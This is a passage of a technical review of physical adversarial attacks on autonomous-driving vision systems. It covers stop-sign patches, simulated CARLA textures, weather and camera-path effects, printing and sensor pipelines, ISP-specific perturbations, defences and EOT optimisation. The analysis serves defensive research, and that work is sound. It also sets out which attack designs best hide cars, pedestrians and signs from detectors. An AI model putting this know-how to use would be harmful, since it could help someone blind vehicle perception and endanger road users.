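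Chen and colleagues photographed each sign indoors from 15 combinations of distance and angle, at distances from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres). The detector failed to report a stop sign as its top result in 93% of the photographs for two of the signs and 73% for the third. It recognised all three at 60 degrees, which Chen and colleagues attribute to not having simulated the distortion of oblique views during optimisation. Fainter versions of the signs succeeded in only 13% to 53% of the photographs, which fits the trade-off that Athalye and colleagues described.

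*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) extended the disputed classifier attack by adding simulated changes in size, position and perspective. YOLO v2 missed a stop sign covered with the adversarial poster in 85.6% of video frames in the laboratory and 72.5% outdoors, at distances of up to 30 feet (9 metres). Faster R-CNN, which the attack did not target directly, missed it in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors.

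Lu and colleagues were therefore right about the perturbations they tested, each of which they had computed from a single image. The disputed road signs were designed to work at several distances and angles, but only against a classifier. Lu and colleagues were wrong, however, to suspect that no pattern could fool a detector over a whole approach. The patterns that succeeded were large and easy to see, and were designed with full access to one detector. Seven other detectors each still found a stop sign in at least 12 of the 15 indoor photographs of Chen and colleagues' third sign.

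### One hundred simulated configurations

These road tests each covered one or two objects in whatever weather there was. Simulation allows much more variation. Phute and colleagues combined ten objects, nine weather conditions, five camera paths, four attack algorithms and three detectors, for a total of 5,400 configurations. Running them all would have taken too long, so they chose 100 by Latin hypercube sampling, which includes each option about equally often. For instance, each object appears ten times.

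In each configuration, they optimised a new texture for the object, with a limit of 128/255, and measured the detector's AP50. They counted an attack as successful if AP50 fell below 0.5. They excluded 14 configurations because the detector missed the object even without an attack. They point out that an ordinary ASR would have counted these misses as successes.

Of the remaining 86 attacks, 40 succeeded, or 46.5%. AP50 fell by at least 0.10 in 62. Success varied greatly between objects:

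| Object | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Traffic light | 8 of 8 |
| Bus | 8 of 10 |
| Bicycle | 5 of 8 |
| Motorcycle | 5 of 8 |
| Bench | 2 of 4 |
| Car | 4 of 8 |
| Parking meter | 4 of 10 |
| Stop sign | 3 of 10 |
| Pedestrian | 1 of 10 |
| Fire hydrant | 0 of 10 |

Phute and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise pedestrians and hydrants mainly by their outline, which a change of texture cannot alter. The differences in how materials pass on the perturbation, described earlier, may also contribute, as may the surroundings. Each object appeared in only one scene, such as a rural junction for the stop sign and a city street for the bus, so the effect of the object cannot be separated from that of its background.

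To compare the five factors, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of success from the options chosen. They then removed one factor at a time and measured how much worse the model fitted. Their measure of fit is McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − ln L / ln L₀

L is the probability that the model assigns to the observed results, and L₀ is the probability assigned by a model that gives every configuration the same chance of success. Removing the object class lowered the fit by 22 percentage points (p = 0.002), and removing the camera path lowered it by 10 (p = 0.020). The effects of weather (4 points, p = 0.84), the attack algorithm (2 points) and the detector (less than 1 point) were not statistically significant.

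Phute and colleagues scored each texture in the weather for which the program had optimised it, so a texture for heavy fog had to work only in heavy fog. The result shows that an attacker can probably find a suitable texture for most kinds of weather, but not that one texture works in all of them. This limits the attack in practice, because someone who paints a real car cannot repaint it whenever the weather changes. Phute and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the effect of weather.

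The sample is also too small to show that weather makes no difference. It averages fewer than ten scored attacks per weather condition. If the true success rate were 50%, the results for two conditions with ten attacks each would have to differ by about 45 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The regression estimates 26 coefficients from 86 results, only 40 of them successes. The researchers therefore added a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, but the penalty also makes the p-values less exact. The contrast between traffic lights and hydrants is large enough to be convincing without a regression. Smaller differences, such as the one between the 56% success rate against Faster R-CNN and the 38% rate against the newer YOLOv11, are not, and Phute and colleagues draw no conclusion from them.

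They are less cautious about the camera paths, writing that success falls as the paths become more complex. This fits the rates of 78% for a fixed, raised camera and 20% for a flyover that varied both distance and angle. But the rate was 65% for a tight orbit around the object and 45% for a wide one, both higher than the 41% for a fixed camera in front of it. Distance may explain part of this, since the tight orbit passes 5 to 10 metres from the object and the wide one 20 to 30.

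Other evidence suggests that weather does affect how well a fixed pattern works. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) concludes from tests with real cars that success depended on lighting, weather, season and distance. However, a patch in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) remained effective in CARLA. The researchers varied seven factors separately, including rain, fog, lighting, distance and rotation, and the share of pixels with a large depth error stayed above 0.2 even in extreme weather. Varying one factor at a time isolates its effect but doesn't show how factors combine. The fog formula predicts that fog and long distance together are worse than either alone.

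### Fixed textures and a random control

In a second experiment, Phute and colleagues kept each texture the same while the conditions changed, which is closer to a real attack. They put three published textures, CAMOU, FCA and RAUCA, on the simulated Audi e-tron and tested them on DETR, a detector none of the three was designed to fool. They also made their own texture against DETR at noon, with no effective limit on the size of the perturbation. The controls were the car's ordinary paint and a random-noise texture. The nine weather tests used a fixed, raised camera, and the four other camera paths were all at noon in clear weather. The table shows the car's AP50, so a low figure means that the detector usually missed it.

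| Condition | Ordinary paint | Random noise | CAMOU | FCA | RAUCA | ALLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dusk | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Night | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Light rain | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium rain | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy rain | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
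| Light fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium fog | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Heavy fog | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fixed camera in front | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Flyover | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Tight orbit | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Wide orbit | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

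Phute and colleagues stress that their own texture and RAUCA hid the car in all nine kinds of weather. The results for random noise matter most, because nobody optimised that texture to fool anything and AP50 still fell to 0.10 at dusk and 0.00 at night. A night-time score of 0.00 for CAMOU, FCA or any other texture is therefore no evidence that its optimisation worked. The same applies in medium rain, heavy rain and heavy fog.

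The detector found the car painted with random noise as reliably as the ordinary one only at noon and in light and medium fog. In these three conditions, RAUCA and the ALLUDE texture clearly worked. FCA worked in the fog but not at noon. CAMOU worked in none of the three, and in heavy fog the detector found the CAMOU car every time while missing the random one. Light rain is a partial test because random noise alone halved the score. RAUCA and the ALLUDE texture still hid the car much better than noise did, while FCA hid it much worse.

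The detector found the car with ordinary paint in every kind of weather, so dim light alone cannot explain the failures. Random noise may make the car look like a dull grey surface that blends into a dark street. Running the detector on a plain grey car would test this. If the detector missed that car too, the cause would be the car's brightness, not its pattern.

The textures rank differently when the camera moves. During the flyover and the tight orbit, the detector found the car more often with the ALLUDE texture than with random noise. RAUCA was the only optimised texture that hid the car better than noise on every path, and its lead was large only in front of the car and in the wide orbit. The program had optimised the ALLUDE texture from one viewpoint, and the texture failed from most others, which fits the earlier findings on stop signs.

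The scores of 0.00 and 1.00 in the weather tests are also partly due to the fixed camera. Both the camera and the car were stationary, so the 48 frames in each test were almost identical and each result describes little more than a single view. None of the tests combined a moving camera with bad weather, although a car approaching an attack at dusk faces both. The simulated streets may also not match any particular real street, a limit of simulators that *AdvScene* (2026) points out. Testing how well the results hold on real streets would require real photographs taken from matching distances and angles.

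The control also changes how other studies should be read. *AdvSerial* (2026) tests patches against roadside pedestrian detectors at simulated distances of 8 to 12 metres. Its highest ASR, 79.17%, occurs both in foggy rain and on clear nights, and the paper interprets the link with weather as a sign that the patch's features are strong. But the ALLUDE results suggest that almost any unusual surface might be hard to detect in poor visibility. Only testing a random patch in the same weather can distinguish between these explanations.

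Such controls are easy to add. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also tests grey, white and random-noise patches in its image experiments. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a car drove towards a pedestrian from 20 metres away. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when they held a blank sheet of paper, and missed them when they wore the printed patch. The blank sheet shows that not just any piece of paper would hide the pedestrian, but a random print would be a better control for whether any busy pattern would.

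### Searching for conditions instead of patterns

Researchers can also search directly for changes of light or angle that can hide an object without any optimised pattern. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) leave all textures unchanged and look for scene settings that make a model fail. They treat the simulator and the model as black boxes. Their program tries many random settings, keeps those where the model performs worst, and trains a generative network to produce more like them. They aim to map whole regions of failure rather than find single examples.

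Hamdi and colleagues attacked YOLOv3 using 100 three-dimensional shapes rendered in Blender. The settings they varied included the camera's distance and the angles of the camera and the light. In CARLA, they attacked a driving model by changing only the camera's position and tilt and the weather. They also cite earlier attacks from 2019 that changed only the pose of the object or camera.

"Attack" is a slightly odd word for this, because someone at the roadside can't control the sun's position or the angle of another car's camera. But an attacker could choose a place and time at which the detector already struggles, and would then need a much weaker perturbation. Developers can use the search to find failures like the 14 that Phute and colleagues excluded, in which the detector missed an unaltered object.

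## Printing, lens, sensor and image processing

In a real attack, the printer alters the pattern before any weather does, and the camera alters it again before the model receives an image. Ordinary objects remain recognisable after these changes, but faint perturbations often do not survive. This is because printers and cameras reproduce what people notice, and attackers keep the perturbation within a bound such as 8/255 so that people will not notice it. A standard simulated frame skips several of these steps.

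### Printing

A screen mixes red, green and blue light, whereas a printer uses inks or toners that absorb light. Inks and toners cannot match every colour on a screen, so saturated colours such as vivid blues and greens come out duller. Laser printers also build intermediate shades from tiny dots of full-strength toner, so two shades a few steps apart may get the same pattern of dots and print identically. Printing rarely limits fine detail, because a 75-centimetre sign printed at 600 dots per inch is almost 18,000 dots wide, while a camera 10 metres away may record it as 30 pixels wide.

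Many attackers add a penalty called the non-printability score to their objective. They print a chart of colours, photograph it, and collect the colours that appear in a set P. A common version of the score is

NPS = Σ min |q − p|

where the sum runs over the colours q of all the patch's pixels, and the minimum is the distance from q to the nearest colour p in P. As Xu and colleagues recount, an early attack with printed spectacle frames combined a limit on colours with a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

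The score is a poor fit for subtle attacks. If P contains 30 colours, hardly any two will be within 8 steps of each other, so the optimisation tends to produce bold blocks of colour. The score also depends on the light and the camera the attacker used to photograph the chart. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven earlier patch attacks in *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*. Four allowed for printing in some way, and none modelled the camera.

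A better printer does not solve the problem. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, used an industrial machine that costs about $35,000. They photographed three printed patches with three cameras and compared the photographs with the same patches inserted digitally. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed, though this counts even a difference of a single step. The largest difference in each comparison averaged 221 out of 255, which is probably too large to be colour error alone and suggests that some edges did not line up.

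### Lens, exposure and shutter

A lens spreads the light from each point of the scene over a small spot, which mixes neighbouring parts of a pattern. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) simulates an automotive camera with a spot about 1.5 micrometres wide at the centre of the image. The simulated camera is based on a sensor with pixels 6 micrometres wide, so at the centre the pixels limit fine detail more than the lens does. Spots are usually larger towards the edges of the image, where a roadside sign appears as the car gets close. Dirt or poor focus enlarges them across the whole image.

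The same sensor has a dynamic range of 55 decibels, so the brightest light it can measure in one exposure is about 560 times as strong as the faintest. A street with a low sun and deep shade can exceed this range. If the camera exposes for the shade, two pale parts of a sunlit sign may both reach the maximum value, and the difference between them disappears.

Long exposures also smear moving objects. CARLA's *SceneCaptureSensor.cpp* (2026), a source file in the simulator, gives exposure times for a driving camera of about 0.1 milliseconds by day and up to about 20 milliseconds at night. Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h past a sign 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side. With a focal length of 400 pixels, the sign moves across the image at about 170 pixels a second. It moves 0.02 pixels during the daytime exposure but more than 3 pixels during the longest night-time exposure, which is enough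 to wipe out narrow vertical stripes.

Many cameras also have a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row. If reading 600 rows takes 20 milliseconds, the camera reads a sign 30 pixels tall in 1 millisecond. The sign moves less than 0.2 pixels in that time, so a rolling shutter hardly affects a painted pattern. It matters much more for flickering light, which leaves bright and dark bands across the image. Guesmi and colleagues describe an attack that uses this effect, and *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) cites GhostStripe, a 2024 attack that uses optical stripes against autonomous driving. *Scratched Lenses* concerns passive attacks on the camera's optics. A simulator that renders all rows at the same instant with a clean lens cannot reproduce the rolling-shutter attacks or the attacks on the optics.

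### Colour filter and noise

Each pixel of a typical colour sensor lies behind a filter that passes one colour, so the camera measures only a third of the colour values in the finished image. The usual arrangement, the Bayer pattern, has twice as many green pixels as red or blue ones, so more fine detail is lost in red and blue than in green.

Some driving cameras measure even less colour. According to *Neural Network Generalization* (2019), the sensor with the 55-decibel range is also available with an RCCC pattern, which has one red pixel for every three pixels without a colour filter. A camera with this pattern records only red light and total light, so it does not register a perturbation that makes a spot bluer and less green but leaves those two amounts unchanged.

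Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, give a model of the raw value at each pixel. Slightly simplified, it is

raw value = b + n_q + κ × min(e_s, e + n_I + n_d)

Light releases e electrons in the pixel. This number varies randomly even under constant light because photons arrive at random. The variation is called shot noise, and its typical deviation is the square root of the average number of electrons. Heat releases another n_I electrons, and n_d is noise that doesn't depend on light. In many descriptions, this term is read noise from the sensor's electronics. The pixel holds at most e_s electrons, so bright areas clip. The sensor multiplies the total by a gain κ, adds a rounding error n_q when converting it to a whole number, and records a black level b even in complete darkness.

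To measure how much real frames vary, Biton and colleagues photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds with a stereo camera, a phone and a dash camera. On average, 78% of the pixels changed between consecutive pictures, and the largest change was about 75 steps out of 255. They attribute these changes to environmental noise. A typical pixel varied far less. If the dash camera's frames were 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, its results correspond to a typical difference of about 4 steps, half the size of an 8/255 perturbation.

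### The image signal processor

The image signal processor (ISP) turns the sensor's raw values into a finished picture. *Adversarial RAW* (Li and Chen, 2022) describes a typical sequence: white balance and gain, demosaicing, denoising, colour and tone correction, and finally conversion and compression.

White balance multiplies the red, green and blue values by different factors to remove the tint of the light. At sunset it raises blue, which restores some of the contrast that a blue pattern lost but also amplifies the noise in that channel. It cannot recover values that clipped earlier.

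Demosaicing estimates the two missing colours at each pixel from neighbouring pixels. This smooths colour changes from one pixel to the next and can create false colours around fine stripes.

Denoising is probably the greatest threat to a faint perturbation. A bilateral filter, for example, averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar value. It preserves an edge between black and white because the two sides are too different to mix, but it smooths away a change of a few intensity levels as if it were noise. Sharpening increases the contrast of fine detail, so an image signal processor (ISP) can also strengthen an attack.

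The tone curve usually resembles the sRGB curve, on which a rise in brightness from 0.05 to 0.07 spans about 12 steps and a rise from 0.80 to 0.82 spans 2 or 3. The same difference in reflected light therefore changes pixel values much less on a white part of a sign than on a dark one.

Compression stores colour more coarsely than brightness and discards faint, fine patterns. If the frame is larger than the model's input, it is then shrunk. Some methods average neighbouring pixels, while the simplest keeps one pixel from each group and discards the rest. Li and Chen alter only the pixels that this simplest method keeps, so that a picture of a ferry, for instance, becomes a picture of a truck when it is shrunk. Someone painting a sign can't carry out this attack, because it requires control of individual pixels in the raw data.

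### How 8/255 loses its contrast

The values in this example are invented but plausible. The perturbation consists of vertical stripes alternately 8 steps lighter and 8 steps darker than a mid-grey of 128. The lighter stripes reflect about 14% more light than the grey, and the darker ones about 13% less.

Suppose that printing preserves 80% of the difference in shade between stripes, and that the lens sends 70% of each point's light to the correct pixel and 15% to the pixel on each side. If the stripes are one pixel wide in the camera's image, both neighbours have the opposite shade, so the lens preserves 0.70 − 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.40 of the printed contrast. If they are two pixels wide, one neighbour has the same shade, and the lens preserves 0.70 + 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.70. The interior of a wider stripe loses no contrast to the lens. Software then halves the image's width by averaging pairs of adjacent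 pixels.

| Stage | One-pixel stripes | Two-pixel stripes | Wide stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design file | ±8.0 | ±8.0 | ±8.0 |
| After printing | ±6.4 | ±6.4 | ±6.4 |
| After the lens | ±2.6 | ±4.5 | ±6.4 |
| After halving the width | 0 | 0 to ±4.5 | ±6.4 |

The result for the two-pixel stripes depends on whether the pairs line up with them.

Compression could remove the narrow stripes even without resizing. JPEG describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. In the example table of the JPEG standard, often treated as quality 50, the strength of the finest vertical stripes is rounded to a multiple of 61. Stripes of ±2.6 have a strength of about 19, which is rounded to zero. A whole block that is 6.4 steps too light has a strength of 51 in a component that is rounded to a multiple of 16, so its strength changes only slightly,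 to 48.

Noise in the finished image increases as the light dims. Suppose that in daylight the light from white paper releases 10,000 electrons per pixel. Mid-grey then releases about 2,200, with shot noise of √2,200, or 47 electrons, which is just over one step in the finished image. At dusk, with a fortieth of the light, mid-grey releases 55 electrons. Shot noise and a read noise of 5 electrons then combine to about 9 electrons, or nearly 10 steps once the camera has brightened the picture, which is more than the signal from even the wide stripes.

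Noise alone may not stop the attack, because a network sums over many pixels. Averaged over 100 pixels, the random errors shrink to about one step, while the effects of a well-computed perturbation all shift the sum in the same direction. Denoising is harder to overcome because it removes the perturbation.

### What a simulated camera includes

CARLA's sensor documentation describes many camera effects, but most of them modify an already rendered image rather than simulate how a sensor forms one.

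| Real stage | CARLA's colour camera |
|---|---|
| Printing | None |
| Lens | Distortion, depth-of-field blur, flare, darker corners; colour fringes off by default |
| Exposure | Automatic exposure and motion blur |
| Colour filter and demosaicing | None listed |
| Sensor noise | Grain added to the render |
| Row-by-row readout | None listed |
| White balance and tone curve | Adjustable |
| Denoising and sharpening in an ISP | None listed |
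| Compression | None listed; 8-bit pixels |

The current source code is more realistic about exposure. In older versions the user set the strength of motion blur. Now CARLA derives an exposure time from the brightness of the scene:

t = N² / 2^EV

N is the lens's f-number, 2 by default, and EV is a measure of brightness that rises by 1 whenever the light doubles. At an EV of 15, roughly full sunlight, t is 0.12 milliseconds. At an EV of 3 it would be half a second, but the code caps it at 20 milliseconds. Film grain remains a separate setting.

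Other simulators model the camera in more detail. The driving simulator monoDrive has settings for a colour filter array and Gaussian noise. *A system for generating complex physically accurate sensor images for automotive applications* (2019) traces full-spectrum light rays through a multi-element lens, including diffraction, and then applies a sensor model. *Neural Network Generalization* uses the same sensor software, ISETCam, and cites several independent studies in which ISETCam's output closely matched measurements of real sensors. This kind of ray tracing is slow, so it is better suited to checking a finished attack than to thousands of trial runs.

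Rendered attacks in CARLA meet Liu and colleagues' definition of realism only relative to other simulated inputs. The claim of identical processing is too strong when they are compared with real images, because a standard simulated frame does not go through printing, colour filtering, photon counting, demosaicing, denoising by an image signal processor, rolling-shutter readout or video compression.

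It is hard to say in general whether leaving out sensor and image-processing stages makes simulated attacks look stronger or weaker. A faint pattern probably benefits from the lack of denoising, while a large patch with bold colours may hardly be affected. Researchers can add some missing stages by running each frame through a colour-filter mosaic, a noise model and image signal processing software. But CARLA has already applied its tone curve and reduced the frame to 8 bits, so they can't recover highlights that the simulator clipped.

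### Photographed printouts

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed perturbed pictures, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to an image classifier. Two reviews from 2019 describe the results differently. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* emphasises that a large portion still fooled the classifier, even though angle and lighting were not controlled. The most successful were made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes each pixel value once, by the full amount allowed. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that the printouts also fooled a phone app, but that they seemed to work only directly in front of the camera, with little variation in light, distance and angle. Both may be right, since conditions can vary little even when nobody controls them.

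Xu and colleagues modelled their printout test on this experiment, using an office laser printer and an iPhone 13 Pro. They tried both projected gradient descent (PGD) and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and varied the bound on the perturbation. The table shows how many of the six pictures the classifier labelled correctly when the attack did not account for printing.

| Bound | FGSM, file | FGSM, print | PGD, file | PGD, print |
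|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 16/255 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The classifier got one of the six unaltered pictures wrong. Each attack at 8/255 made it misclassify five more on screen and two more on paper. Raising the PGD bound from 2/255 to 8/255 made no difference on paper. FGSM prints fooled the classifier no more often than PGD prints, so the advantage that Kurakin and colleagues saw does not appear here, although six pictures are too few to rule it out.

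On the digital files, PGD needed at most two steps to fool the classifier on every picture. Further steps made the files more effective but did not make the prints correspondingly more effective, presumably because they refined details that the printer could not reproduce. Xu and colleagues consider printing the major obstacle, but they never photographed the same files on a screen, which would have separated the printer's effect from the camera's. When PGD took the printed photographs into account, using the straight-through estimator, a bound of 4/255 was enough to fool the classifier on all six prints.

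Biton and colleagues tested larger patches with no such bound. They made patches for a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant, and attacked YOLOv3 with DPatch and Faster R-CNN with a variant, Robust DPatch. The camera was half a metre away. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch, and 0.90 with the same patch printed as a sticker. Printing and photographing the patch therefore removed more than three quarters of the drop in confidence.

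The results differ widely between objects, which the averages do not show. YOLOv3's confidence in the cup fell from 0.97 to 0.24 with the digital patch and to 0.58 with the sticker. Its confidence in the stop sign fell from 1.00 to 0.82 with the digital patch but was 0.99 with the sticker. For the potted plant, confidence was higher with the sticker (0.87) than with no patch (0.81), so differences of a few hundredths may not mean much.

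A detector can also lose confidence in an object without missing it. Many systems accept boxes with a confidence above 0.5, and even the digital patches pushed only two of the ten results below that. The study therefore shows that weak attacks become weaker in print, but it provides less evidence about attacks strong enough to push confidence well below the threshold. Biton and colleagues then optimised patches using a projector and a real camera, and these patches hid the cup entirely. That supports their diagnosis, although a projector, unlike a sticker, adds light to the surface.

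These results are consistent with *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a paper on traffic sign patches, which notes that physical attacks often need larger perturbations than digital ones. The results do not prove that small perturbations are harmless.

### Perturbations for one camera

If processing changes a perturbation, an attack may work on one camera and fail on another that feeds the same model. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, tested this with 1,000 pictures and four ISPs. Two were chips, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali-C71, and two were simple programs, one that only demosaiced the image and one that also applied a bilateral filter. They showed the pictures on a monitor, photographed them, and added the perturbation to the raw data. Because the chips provide no gradients, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate each chip.

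The bold figures in the table show how often the classifier output the attacker's chosen label. The other figures show how often the same perturbation caused any error with a different ISP.

| Made for | Myriad 2 | Mali-C71 | Bilateral filter | Demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | **93.5%** | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Mali-C71 | 34.3% | **94.4%** | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Bilateral filter | 29.8% | 18.9% | **97.3%** | 94.3% |
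| Demosaicing only | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | **98.2%** |

The bottom row is the most relevant to simulation, because a program that only does demosaicing is closest to a simulator's simple camera. About three quarters of the perturbations made for that program failed on the two chips, even though any wrong label counted as a success.

Phan and colleagues then set up the optimisation to leave the other ISPs' results unchanged. Transfer to those ISPs fell below 5%, while success on the intended ISP stayed above 92%. An attacker could use such a perturbation to target one manufacturer's cars, and a test with any other camera would probably miss it.

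The paper calls these physical ISP attacks, but an attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the chip. The lens experiment is closer to a real attack because the researchers displayed the perturbation on a monitor and photographed it. They report that perturbations made for one of two lenses succeeded about 90% of the time on that lens and less than 10% of the time on the other, with the same ISP behind both. They had to raise the perturbation bound to 0.08, about 20 steps out of 255, to compensate for losses on the way to the sensor. The camera stood on a tripod facing the screen, so the results are probably a best case for the attacker.

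Wei and colleagues tried to make a patch that works on any camera. Their program alternates between improving the patch and adjusting six settings of a simulated ISP to weaken it. They then photographed a person carrying the printed patch with six cameras, taking 20 pictures with each:

| Patch | Lowest ASR | Highest ASR | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AdvPatch (2019) | 0% | 35% | 18% |
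| T-SEA (2023) | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Their patch, no ISP | 55% | 85% | 70% |
| Their patch, random ISP settings | 50% | 80% | 68% |
| Their patch, adversarial ISP settings | 90% | 100% | 96% |

The older AdvPatch succeeded in 7 of 20 pictures taken with a Canon camera and in none taken with an iPhone, so a test with a single camera can be very misleading. Among the paper's own versions of its patch, varying the ISP settings at random did not help, but choosing the worst settings for the patch raised the average by about 26 percentage points. Even the version without a simulated ISP did far better than AdvPatch, so simulating the ISP explains only part of the newer patch's lead.

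Wei and colleagues' digital tests do not support their claim that ISP processing inherently weakens attacks. AdvPatch's ASR rose from 19.7% on the original images to between 22.9% and 38.3% under four ISP settings, and the ASR of their own patch also rose under all four. Even the ASR of random noise rose, from 7.3% to as much as 14.9%, which suggests that the processing sometimes makes people harder to detect regardless of what they carry.

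Bold patches like theirs also withstand JPEG compression, which would erase the faint stripes in the worked example. In the physical test, JPEG reduced the ASR of their full patch only from 95.8% to 93.3%, and it raised the ASR of the two weaker versions from about 70% to 90%.

None of the six cameras was automotive. Four were phones, whose processing is designed to make pictures attractive. The simulated ISP did not cover exposure time, aperture or sensitivity. Phan and colleagues used automotive chips, but they tested faint perturbations on a classifier. Testing bold patches on a detector with several real driving cameras would close this gap.

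### Reprocessing images as a defence

Zhang and colleagues use the ISP's effect as a defence. One neural network converts the incoming image into an estimate of the raw sensor data. A second network and a conventional ISP program each convert this estimate back into an image, and the model receives a blend of the two, with 70% of the weight on the network's version. The idea is that raw data from real cameras has a characteristic structure that a computed perturbation lacks, so the conversion removes the perturbation. The defence needs no adversarial examples for training and works with different models.

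A classifier protected in this way was right 66% of the time against a PGD attack with a bound of 4/255, compared with 50% for the best of six other preprocessing defences and 22% for JPEG compression. With Faster R-CNN, average precision under the same kind of attack was 60%, compared with 47% for the best alternative. Training the networks on synthetic raw data, made from finished pictures with artificial noise, instead of real raw data reduced accuracy against PGD from 66% to 47%. A defence trained on simulated frames would probably have a similar problem.

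The defence is much weaker against an attacker who knows about it. An attack that uses the same principle as the straight-through estimator to get around preprocessing reduced the classifier's accuracy to 39%, compared with less than 7% for the other defences.

Zhang and colleagues tested only digital attacks, in which the perturbation is added after the camera has captured the image. A printed patch is captured through a real lens, sensor and ISP, so its raw data has the same structure as that of any other object in the scene. Converting the image back to raw data may blur a fragile pattern, but there is little reason to expect it to remove a bold one.

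Adversarial training worked better against the patches that Wei and colleagues printed. It reduced the attack success rate of their full patch from 95.8% to zero, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. But the retrained detector's average precision was 96% on digital images with the patch and only 85% on images without it. The detector had apparently learned to treat the patch as a sign of a person, which would not help against a patch with a different design.

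## Optimising a perturbation through a renderer without gradients

Game engines provide no gradients, so researchers have used other methods to compute perturbations that still work in shadow, at different distances and when captured by a camera. They have averaged over random conditions, trained neural networks to approximate the engine, and used gradients from a simpler renderer.

### Where the chain breaks

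A white-box attack works backwards from the detector's output. Software such as PyTorch records every operation in the detector and uses the chain rule to calculate how each pixel of the frame affects the detector's confidence. An attacker who controls only the paint needs one more factor:

change in confidence per change in texture = (change in confidence per change in frame) × (change in frame per change in texture)

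PyTorch supplies the first factor. The second depends on the engine, which outputs finished pixels without a record of the operations that produced them.

Some of these operations also have no useful gradient. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, point to rasterisation, the step that decides which surface each pixel shows. Each decision is yes-or-no, so when an edge moves slightly, a pixel either stays the same or jumps to another colour. But when the object and the camera stay still, these decisions do not depend on the paint. Most of the gradient therefore exists for texture attacks, although the engine doesn't provide it.

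The attacker could measure the gradient by changing one texture value at a time and rendering the scene again. A texture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels has about 12.6 million values, so at 30 frames a second a single optimisation step would take almost five days. Many measurements would also be zero, because each frame pixel draws on about a hundred texture pixels, and a small change to one of them is lost when the engine rounds the colour.

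Trial and error is practical only with far fewer values. Yang and colleagues use something like it to shape the rectangles they paint on a simulated road. There are at most five rectangles with four shape values each, and for each value their program composes two extra versions of the frame and compares them. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator*, reduce the number of values by enlarging and repeating a small pattern. They then search for the best pattern without gradients from either the detector or the renderer, and the results look like mosaics.

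### Expectation over transformation

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with the fact that the attacker does not know which frame the camera will record. Athalye and colleagues choose a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations, changes of light and camera noise, and look for the perturbation d that works best on average:

maximise E[log P(target | t(x + d)) − λ D(t(x + d), t(x))], with t drawn from T

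E is the average over the transformations, and P is the probability that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen label. D measures how different the perturbed and original objects look after the transformation, and λ sets how heavily the attacker penalises that difference. Athalye and colleagues measure D in a colour space where colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people.

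Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the program estimates it from a fresh sample at each step. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views and reused up to 80% of each batch because calculating new views was slow.

EOT still needs a gradient through every transformation. With a simple renderer, this is easy to get, because for a fixed view each frame pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant:

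frame = M × texture + b

Athalye and colleagues modified a standard renderer to output which point of the texture each screen pixel shows. This gives M, and therefore the gradient. They recalculated M and b for each new view.

"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" uses random changes to the image instead of a detailed model of the printer or camera. It multiplies the brightness by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 and each colour channel by one between 0.7 and 1.3, and adds random shifts and noise. In simulation, with 200 textures made for ten objects, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 83.4% of random views on average, compared with 96.4% for 1,000 flat pictures.

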